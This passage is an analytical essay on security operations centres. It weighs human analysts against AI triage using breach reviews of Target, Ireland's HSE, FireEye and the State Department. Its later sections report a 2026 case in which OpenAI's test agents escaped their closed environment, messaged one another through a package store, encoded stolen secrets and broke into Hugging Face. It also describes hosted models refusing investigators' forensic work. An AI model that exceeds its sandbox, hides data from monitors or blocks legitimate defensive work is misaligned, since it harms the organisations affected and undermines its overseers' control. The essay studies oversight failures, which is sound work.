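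The way analysts at the university SOC handled the agent's drafts fits the survey quite well. They let the agent do the searching, then used its draft nearly unchanged or wrote their own, and they rarely argued with it or corrected its work. They did come to rely on an agent that did half the job, which seems to conflict with the survey. But they had seen the tool improve in response to their complaints, and people who only imagine shared work may picture something more annoying.

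This preference is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. Reviewing an agent's verdict is the sort of in-between task that the analysts said they didn't want, and people may do unwelcome work carelessly. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that staff accept it. That is a reasonable goal for a manager, but the survey measured what analysts like, and the division of work they prefer may not catch the most attacks.

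### Breach costs and detection times

Companies most want to know whether trained staff or AI tools reduce the damage from attacks. Security vendors often answer with figures on the cost of breaches, but some of these figures don't come from actual breaches. Microsoft advertises that its security products reduce "breach-related cost exposure" by up to 75%. According to the small print, this is a projection for a fictional retailer with 10,000 employees and $5 billion in revenue. Microsoft paid the consultancy Forrester for the study, and Forrester built the projection from interviews with customers about their experiences.

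IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches rests on better evidence because it covers organisations that suffered one. It compares average costs at organisations that use AI widely in security with those at organisations that don't, and it makes similar comparisons for staff shortages. These comparisons are hard to interpret because companies with money for AI can also afford backups, lawyers and overnight staff. A company that is short of security staff may be short of money for everything else, including replacing old systems that are easy to break into.

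Studying only organisations that had a breach can also bias comparisons between security teams. Suppose two companies each face ten attacks, eight that would cost $1 million each and two that would cost $10 million each. The first company stops none of them and loses $28 million, an average of $2.8 million per breach. The second has a skilled team that stops the eight smaller attacks, so it loses $20 million, an average of $10 million per breach. Comparing these averages would make the better team look more than three times worse. The bias could also run the other way, if a team stopped only the most expensive attacks.

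Detection times have a similar weakness. The incident response company Mandiant publishes a yearly median for dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. That median can fall because SOCs are getting better or because the mix of attackers has changed. Suppose thieves who quietly copy data go unnoticed for 60 days, while ransomware gangs reveal themselves after five days by demanding money. If ransomware rises from 40% of cases to 60%, the median drops from 60 days to five, even if no analyst or tool has improved. The figures also leave out intruders who are never found, so a SOC that starts catching intruders who have been inside for years will raise its own average dwell time.

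## What reviews of past breaches say about people and alerts

In a review of a single breach, investigators can trace an alert from the tool that raised it to the person who read it, and sometimes to the decision that let an intruder stay. A median detection time across hundreds of breaches leaves out this detail. At the American retailer Target and at Ireland's health service, tools raised alerts but the response failed. At the security company FireEye and the US State Department, staff looked into a small oddity and each uncovered a spying campaign.

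### Target's unanswered alerts

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff reconstructed the attack in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), using press reports and outside analyses because Target had not finished its own forensic examination.

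The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had put card-stealing malware on most of Target's tills. They also installed a second program on an internal server to send the stolen data out of the network, and updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's malware detection system, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert at each installation. Symantec's antivirus software had detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

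Stolen data began to leave Target's network on 2 December, which gave staff about two days after the first FireEye alert to stop the theft. Target learned of the breach only on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted the company.

The committee's staff conclude that Target appears to have failed to respond to several warnings, but they don't establish who read the alerts or what those people thought of them. One alert had the generic name "malware.binary", from which an analyst could have learned very little. The staff suggest that Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently, but this is a guess, because the staff had no figures for how many alerts the team received.

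Hackers at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, set off almost 60,000 alarms that staff viewed as false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net. At 12 alerts an hour, reading them one by one would take about 5,000 hours. Software that grouped related alarms could have greatly reduced that work, so the number of alarms alone doesn't show whether the staff were careless or the tool was unusable.

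FireEye's software could also have deleted the malware at Target automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. Experts quoted in the same post told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function was known for wrongly flagging harmless data, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. Requiring a person to approve deletions was a reasonable choice, provided that somebody then acted on the alerts.

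Poor judgement, too few staff, unclear responsibility or a lack of authority could each explain why nobody acted on the alerts. The committee's staff cite a Wall Street Journal report that Target's security employees had raised concerns about weaknesses in the payment system before the attack, which suggests that some of them had good judgement and little influence. But those concerns were separate from the alerts, and the evidence doesn't establish why nobody acted on the alerts themselves.

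### Ireland's health service

There is a much fuller account of the attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, draws on more than 2,500 documents and other records and on interviews with over 190 people.

At about 01:00 on 14 May 2021, intruders ran Conti, a ransomware program that encrypts files so their owner can't use them. The HSE's management estimated that Conti encrypted 80% of the IT environment. Many healthcare workers went back to pen and paper, and the recovery took more than four months.

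The intruders had got in eight weeks earlier, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. Several warnings came before the encryption, most of them about Cobalt Strike, a program ransomware groups commonly use to control other people's computers remotely.

| Date in 2021 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | HSE antivirus detects Cobalt Strike and a password-stealing tool on the first infected computer | No investigation |
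| 7 May | HSE antivirus detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | HSE staff do not pick up the alerts for five days |
| 10 May | Antivirus at "Hospital C" detects Cobalt Strike on two systems | The hospital's security provider says the risk is low, and the hospital takes it no further |
| 12 May | The HSE's security provider emails about alerts on two servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE runs the scans the same day |
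| 12 May, evening | "Hospital A" reports an attack that seems to come from the HSE | The HSE investigates the next day and decides that Hospital A is the source |
| 13 May | The HSE's provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asks the server team to restart servers |

HSE staff read the later warnings and acted on them quickly, so the scans of 12 May would have counted as a success if response time were the only measure. But scans and restarts are ways to fix a faulty machine, and Cobalt Strike on several servers at once suggests that a person is active inside the network. Restarting a server does not lock out someone who already has administrators' passwords.

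PwC attributes this response to staff having too little security expertise to see what the detections meant, and to the HSE having no process for handling them. The exchange with Hospital A supports the first explanation. The hospital had asked about two network addresses, and HSE staff established that both belonged to the HSE's own servers. They still concluded that the HSE was under threat from the hospital, "not the other way around", and did not connect the hospital's report with the antivirus alerts.

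Staff numbers also mattered. The HSE had about 15 people in security roles, including two students, for more than 70,000 devices, and only five worked in security operations. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and illness. The HSE didn't attempt round-the-clock monitoring, even for its antivirus system. More staff might have noticed the 7 May alerts that day. But most of the security teams came from general IT, and more people with the same background might only have ordered the same scans sooner.

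The HSE also had no single person at senior or management level in charge of cybersecurity, and no documented plan for responding to an attack. Its contract with the security provider included an emergency response service, but nobody used it.

That last failure seems more likely to have come from not recognising an emergency than from lacking the authority to act. On the morning of the attack, HSE staff found encrypted servers at 04:36 and invoked the critical incident process five minutes later. On a call at 05:10, network and infrastructure specialists decided to disconnect the national health network. If the HSE could do that so quickly, it could presumably have telephoned a contractor the day before, although different employees may have made the two decisions.

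The evidence therefore points mainly to poor judgement caused by a lack of expertise. The staff shortage probably explains much of the delay between 7 and 12 May, and without anyone in charge, no one was responsible for connecting the warnings.

### Two organisations that stopped the same attack

The intruders also reached other organisations on the Irish health network, and two prevented the encryption. Hospital A brought in an incident response company on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall settings and used security software it already had. The Department of Health received an alert from its security provider on 13 May. It contacted the national cybersecurity centre and hired specialists, who installed software that blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of its systems. PwC thinks a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread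 encryption there.

This is the most informative comparison in any of these reviews, because different people faced the same attackers in the same week. It is still a loose comparison, since the HSE had about 4,000 locations and tens of thousands of outdated computers and could not have locked down its network as easily as a single hospital. The Department of Health's success also depended on both its specialists' judgement and the software they had installed, which blocked the ransomware.

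Neither organisation relied only on its own employees, so the expertise a team needs can come from outside. But a specialist who assumes a tool has worked can give worse advice than a concerned non-specialist. Hospital C also sought outside advice, and its provider judged the risk to be low because it believed the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. According to PwC's timeline, the software had detected the malicious files but failed to quarantine them.

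Like Target, the HSE had a tool that could have blocked some of the malware but had set it to monitor rather than block. Blocking alone would probably not have been enough, since Hospital A still needed specialists to contain the attack even though its antivirus software deleted malware from several systems. But leaving a tool in monitoring mode makes sense only if someone is reading its alerts, and nobody at the HSE was doing so reliably.

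### A second phone at FireEye

FireEye, which made Target's detection system, was itself breached in 2020. In written testimony to Congress, FireEye said it discovered the intrusion through a "peculiar alert" in late November. A second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive the codes that staff needed, along with a password, to log in.

Many employees register a new phone when a popular model comes out, so the alert had an obvious innocent explanation. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, says in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* that staff still asked the employee whether he had registered a new phone, and he had not. Mandia calls it a "severity-zero alert", apparently meaning one of the lowest priority.

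This is almost exactly the call that an analyst would make to the clerk in the Lisbon case, and it takes little time. If 600 employees changed phones in a year and each call took five minutes, calling all of them would take 50 hours.

A call like this needs little training, and software could send the same question if it used a channel the intruder didn't control. FireEye's investigation after the call is much better evidence for the value of skilled staff. More than 100 employees worked almost around the clock for weeks. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) reports that they went through 50,000 lines of source code and found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a product from the software company SolarWinds. The discovery mattered far beyond FireEye, because by Mandia's estimate the same intruders had broken into at least 60 other organisations.

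FireEye investigated breaches for a living, and few other companies could assign 100 specialists to an incident. Current AI models can read code much faster than people, so an investigation that needed that many staff in 2020 might need fewer today.

FireEye's tools and trained staff missed the intruders for several months, until the phone appeared. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* describes them connecting for three hours one day and then staying away for a week. This is also FireEye's account of its own breach, and a security company has good reason to emphasise the alert it followed up over the activity it missed.

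### The State Department's custom rule

The Cyber Safety Review Board's independent *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers the discovery of another spying campaign, in which a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. Such keys sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the group could forge tokens and open mailboxes without a password.

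The US State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion, in mid-June. Its SOC had written a detection rule called "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of access to individual mailboxes. Staff had listed every application that normally opened the department's mail and recorded how each one behaved. Their rules raised an alert when an unfamiliar application appeared or a familiar one behaved unusually.

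The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi alert had produced false positives before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been normal. The department classed the alert as moderate, but its staff investigated, contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June and worked through a holiday weekend. They narrowed their analysis partly by recognising that the targeted mailboxes belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which an outsider could not have told from the log alone.

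People did much of the important work long before the alert. The SOC based its rules on three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access, and software then applied those rules to a log too large for anyone to read. An analyst still had to decide that a moderate alert, from a rule that had raised false alarms before, was worth a weekend's work. The discovery depended on both analysts and automation, so it is poor evidence for choosing one over the other.

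It also depended on a mailbox log that came only with Microsoft's more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had bought. The Commerce Department, another victim, had a very different experience.

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest access reported | 13 June | 6 June |
| How it learned of the intrusion | Its own alerts, 15–16 June | Microsoft told it, 23 June |
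| Detailed mailbox log from before discovery | Yes | No |

State found the intruders within about three days of their earliest reported access, while Commerce learned of them only when Microsoft told it, after 17 days. Commerce didn't have the log that State's rule needed, so the difference doesn't show that State had better analysts. Microsoft later switched the log on for Commerce, but it recorded only new activity, so the department had to rely on partial records of what the intruders had already done.

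America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later simulated the theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the mailbox log. A SOC with that log had a fair chance of detecting them. But the Cyber Safety Review Board was told that few organisations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The board doesn't describe a victim that had the log but no such rule, which would be the most useful comparison.

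Microsoft had plenty of specialists and internal logs that its customers couldn't see, yet it learned of the intrusion from a customer. The board criticises it for this. Data and expertise were apparently not enough when nobody was checking for this particular misuse.

Once alerted, the experts also made mistakes. Microsoft assumed at first that the intruders had used infected devices or stolen passwords. Relying on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days fruitlessly collecting devices from victims. Microsoft took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens.

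Meanwhile, State's analysts had confirmed the intrusion but could not end it, because only Microsoft could disable the key. The intruders opened six more of the department's accounts between 21 and 24 June. Better judgement might have been enough to prevent the encryption at the HSE, whereas State's analysts judged the alert correctly and still could not shut the intruders out.

### Cases with AI triage

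All four intrusions happened before AI agents began to triage alerts in ordinary SOCs, so they can't show how people behave when an agent has already classified the alert. Stories about newer tools often come from the companies that make them. In Axios' *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings* (2026), the security company Dream says one of its AI agents was the first to uncover an espionage campaign that used fake American policy documents. Dream believes this is the first known case of an AI agent detecting a China-linked spying campaign.

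The claim may be true, but it concerns one success chosen by the seller. To judge the agent, readers would need to know how many harmless files it flagged in the same period, how many attacks it missed, and what Dream's analysts did to confirm what it found. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is more informative because AI triage and an on-call team both played a part.

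### What breach reviews leave out

Organisations rarely commission long reports about attacks that an analyst stopped. PwC describes the successes at Hospital A and the Department of Health only because the HSE failed. This selection makes ignored alerts look like stronger evidence of a bad team than they are.

Suppose two SOCs each face 100 attacks, all of which set off an alert. The first stops 95 and the second stops 50. If reviewers study only the successful attacks, they examine five cases at the first SOC and 50 at the second, and in every case they find an alert that nobody acted on in time. Finding such an alert after a breach therefore doesn't show whether the team was excellent or mediocre.

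The FireEye and State Department cases have the opposite bias. They became famous because a minor alert turned out to be important, and nobody has published a record of the new-phone alerts that turned out to be employees' own phones. The board mentions earlier false positives from Big Yellow Taxi but doesn't say how many. Investigating the next alert would be an easy decision after five false positives, but after 5,000 it might have taken analysts away from better leads.

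Knowing the outcome also makes an alert look more obvious. Anyone reading about the Target breach today sees "malware.binary" in a short list of missed warnings and knows that 40 million cards were stolen. The analyst on duty would have seen it among an unknown number of other alerts. PwC calls the intruders' behaviour at the HSE "noisy", as it was to an expert who had the relevant records side by side, but the HSE's staff received those records as separate emails over two days, along with their other work.

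A single case also can't separate the many possible causes of a breach. PwC lists 49 key findings on the technical side alone and finds high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 controls it considers most effective against this kind of ransomware attack. Fixing a few of these problems might have been enough, but one attack can't show which ones. PwC also measured the HSE against its own framework of security controls, and that may have influenced which faults it looked for.

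Even a careful review may be unable to determine who could have seen a warning, because sometimes the evidence no longer exists. The ransomware attack on the HSE encrypted the server that collected its antivirus alerts, so the HSE couldn't establish which detections had reached the central console beforehand. The Cyber Safety Review Board had far better records, but its dates still seem out of order, with Microsoft disabling the stolen key on 24 June and discovering on 26 June that intruders were using it.

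Reviews cannot show how different staff would have handled the same incident, but an exercise could come close. Researchers could use software like the SAIBERSOC system, which replays attacks inside a SOC, to present a reconstruction of the HSE's alerts from 7 to 13 May to 40 analysts who don't know the case, half of them with specialist security training. The alerts would appear in their original order, mixed with harmless ones, and researchers would count how many people in each group ordered a scan and how many called for help. Repeating the exercise with an AI agent's summary attached to each alert would show whether the summaries helped either group connect the warnings. The results would probably overstate how well both groups would do in a real incident, since people in an exercise expect an attack and the HSE's staff did not.

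## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, where AI triage met a human on-call team

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's software detected the attack over a weekend but did not call the people who could stop it, whereas staff at Ireland's health service had read their warnings and misjudged them. OpenAI's staff investigated warnings of their own but let the tests continue.

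### A warning that didn't page anyone

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in the signals from its security software. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits this system with discovering the attack by connecting several signals. It does not mention any delay in responding.

The company disclosed the delay on 27 July in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, summarises the timeline in *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). According to that summary, an AI security agent connected the signals but rated the result too low to page the on-call team, which delayed the responders.

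Another summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), also describes a severity rating that was too low, but claims that the signals were never correlated during the attack. That would mean the company needed better detection, whereas ZenML's account implies that it mainly needed a better rule for when to call someone. Hugging Face's own statement supports ZenML's account, because it credits the correlation of signals with flagging the attack.

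Neither summary gives the length of the delay in hours or the time of the first warning, but the times in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and noze's summary are enough to set an upper limit on the delay.

| Time (UTC) | Hours since first access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | 0 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| Saturday, 16:07 | 11.5 | Agents run their own commands on a server |
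| Saturday, 22:43 | 18 | Agents have administrator rights on several groups of servers |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | 44 | Agents download private source code |
| Monday, 14:14 | 57.6 | Last recorded action, after staff cut off access |

The delay was probably less than 57.6 hours, since the software first needed something to detect and the staff then needed time to respond. Hugging Face said on a Thursday that the detection and response had happened "earlier this week", which suggests that people got involved on Monday, or on Sunday at the earliest.

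The harm from the missed call depends on when the software raised the warning. If the warning came on Saturday morning, a prompt call might have confined the damage to a few servers. A warning on Sunday would have come too late to keep the agents from getting administrator rights, but early enough to prevent the theft of source code.

Once the security team was involved, it identified the component that the agents were exploiting, shut it down and cut off the agents' network access. The company later rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. ZenML does not say how long containment took after the team learned of the attack, so this case does not show how quickly the team worked.

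### When to wake someone up

Hugging Face says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Faster paging alone would not have fixed the failure in July, because the software had rated the warning's severity too low. ZenML also lists critical alerts for certain patterns of behaviour, a change that comes closer to addressing the fault. Neither ZenML nor Hugging Face reports a test of the more important question, whether the software now rates such attacks correctly.

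Lowering the threshold for a page means waking people for more false alarms. The cost rule in Chowdhury and Tanvir's proposed display can give a rough idea of how many are worth accepting. Suppose that a needless call at night costs two hours of work, while leaving a real intrusion until Monday costs 1,000 hours. A call is then worthwhile if the probability of a real intrusion is at least

2 / (2 + 1,000) = 0.2%

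At that threshold, the team could accept about 500 calls for each real intrusion. With one call every night, they could expect to wait more than 16 months for a real one. By then, the person on call might be ignoring the calls, so a sensible threshold also has to account for how many false alarms people will tolerate.

A company could instead let the software cut off an intruder by itself, as Microsoft's attack disruption feature does. That would have saved hours at Hugging Face if the software had recognised how serious the attack was. But the software rated the warning too low to wake anyone, so it presumably would not have disconnected part of the company's service either.

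Hugging Face could test the handover directly by running simulated attacks like SAIBERSOC's at random hours, including nights and weekends, and recording when the software raised a warning, when it paged someone and when that person acted. These times would distinguish detection problems, which delay the warning, from staffing or training problems, which delay the response to a page. In the 2026 intrusion, the failure occurred between the warning and the page.

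### Analysing 17,000 actions

After finding the intrusion, the responders had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them failed attempts. A panel at SANS, a security training organisation, concluded that nothing in the attack was new. An experienced analyst could therefore probably have recognised the individual steps, but the number of them made the work difficult. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

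Hugging Face ran AI analysis agents over the whole log. The agents reconstructed the order of events, extracted traces that could help find the intruders elsewhere, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The claim is plausible, since at 30 seconds per event, reviewing 17,000 events would take one person about 142 hours, or a team of six about three working days. Skilled analysts would filter the log before reading it, which could save a lot of that time. But nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, so "days" is the company's estimate. The reported hours also covered only the first analysis. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data, and it published its full timeline two weeks after the intrusion ended.

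Some evidence suggests that the analysis was more thorough as well as faster. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the passwords, access keys and other secrets that responders eventually identified. The agents had encoded the rest, and responders worked out the encoding with the model's help. If they had replaced only the secrets found by the simple search, the other three-quarters might have gone on working. Hugging Face reduced that risk by also replacing credentials for systems that the agents had not directly accessed.

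The responders may still have missed other secrets, and the published accounts include no error rate for the model's reconstruction. An error in the timeline could matter less than mistaking real activity for a decoy, which might lead the team to leave an intruder's way in open.

### When the hosted models refused

The responders first used commercial models hosted by other companies for this work. To analyse the attack, they had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safety restrictions blocked many of these requests. Hugging Face says the restrictions could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face's finding that they "refused a large part of that work".

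The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and check such a model before they need it. The advice suits its business of hosting downloadable models, but it is still sensible because a team that discovers a refusal during an incident loses time. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost.

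The switch depended on an unusual kind of human expertise. Staff had to recognise that the refusals came from safety restrictions, find a model good enough for the task and run it on suitable hardware. People at a company that hosts AI models are much more likely to know how to do this than analysts in an ordinary SOC. Training analysts to recognise attacks would not give them this ability, but a tested backup model and written instructions might.

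### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. In the two months before the breach, the agents started leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and some reached the internet. OpenAI's report describes four times its tools or staff noticed signs of this.

The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what it did with this information.

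On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. SOC analysts reason similarly when they close an alert that came from an authorised penetration test, and they are usually right. At OpenAI, the responders identified the source correctly, but that didn't make the activity harmless, because the agents were already acting outside the limits of the test.

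The third warning came on Sunday 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made the software store unavailable. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

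The response on 5 July would have looked very good by MTTR, because the team replaced the damaged system within hours. But the detection and response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though responders had found it eight days earlier. The repair to the store did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around the restrictions.

OpenAI reports no alert from its own monitoring during the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff evidently did not yet suspect their own agents.

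The fourth warning came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison gives the same explanation of how OpenAI found out, based on a talk by the company. OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended and 23 days after its on-call staff had advised against stopping the earlier test.

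This exchange, like FireEye's question about the second phone, gave investigators information missing from their own logs. But OpenAI's staff were trying to protect some exposed credentials, and they learned from the reply, without having asked, that their agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Where each response broke down

OpenAI's staff saw all four warnings and investigated at least three, but something different went wrong each time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view. That is fair as a judgement of the company as a whole.

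| Warning | What the tools did | What people did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Connected signals into a warning | Cut off the agents once involved | The severity rating was too low to page anyone |
| OpenAI, late May | No alert reported | An internal team saw the agents breaking the rules | Response leaders still did not know about the message board in early July |
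| OpenAI, 27 June | Detected a network scan | Traced it to a test and advised letting the test run | People misjudged the danger |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Raised an alert after an outage | Rebuilt the store and resumed testing | Earlier findings had not reached response leaders |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face | Stopping them took more than five hours |

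Hugging Face's software failed to involve people. OpenAI's three alerts all came on a weekend but still reached staff, who either underestimated the problem or did not pass on everything they knew. Hugging Face's new paging rule would therefore have done little to prevent OpenAI's mistakes in June and early July.

OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the same limit had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

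The rule's effect on the 27 June decision would have depended on what staff counted as a false positive. An agent had scanned the network, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But someone who considers everything an authorised test does harmless might have called the scan a false positive and let the test run. OpenAI also plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has authority to stop a test, which could remove some of that ambiguity.

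OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitoring would have raised in the same period. An earlier page also helps only if the person who answers it stops the test.

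### Who has checked these accounts

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, examined part of the incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company for the assessment. But their investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, according to METR (2026) and Redwood Research, and all four of OpenAI's warnings fell outside those dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at that week.

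METR and Redwood Research also excluded OpenAI's investigation process. Their report is therefore useful evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it can't confirm who saw the warnings or why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but doesn't specify whether those findings include the decision on 27 June.

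The accounts by Hugging Face and OpenAI agree on the basic events, including the replaced credentials. They are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline, as Forlini reports. Each company also had reasons to present its response favourably, so the claims that AI saved days of work and that new monitoring would have caught the agents earlier deserve caution. The admissions that the software rated an attack too low and that on-call staff let a dangerous test continue are more credible, because neither company gains much by inventing them.

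### What the responders' skill contributed

The intrusion offers some evidence for the value of skilled people. The software did not page Hugging Face's staff over the weekend, but they later found and closed the agents' entry point. When the first models they tried refused to help, they found another. The AI analysis tools did much of the forensic work, but people had to set them up and decide what to do with the results.

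It's unclear from this case how much of this depended on training because, as with other post-incident reviews, there is no comparison with different staff facing the same alerts. Neither company describes the experience or training of the people involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the OpenAI responders who advised against stopping the test were newcomers or experts. A network scan might have alarmed newcomers enough to stop the test immediately but might have seemed normal to people used to hacking tests.

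The incident also can't show whether Hugging Face's staff improved on the AI triage tool's ratings. They responded to a real attack that the tool had rated too low, but the company hasn't published how often its staff dismiss real warnings or how often the tool rates harmless activity too high. The staff might have ignored the same warning if it had arrived on Saturday among 50 false ones.

The mistakes at OpenAI show that having people investigate an alert is not enough. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew which agents had caused the alert and that those agents were communicating in an unexpected way, but they saw no need to intervene. A course on network scans would have taught them little they didn't already know. They needed either a better understanding of what the agents might do next or a rule that required them to stop the test while they found out.
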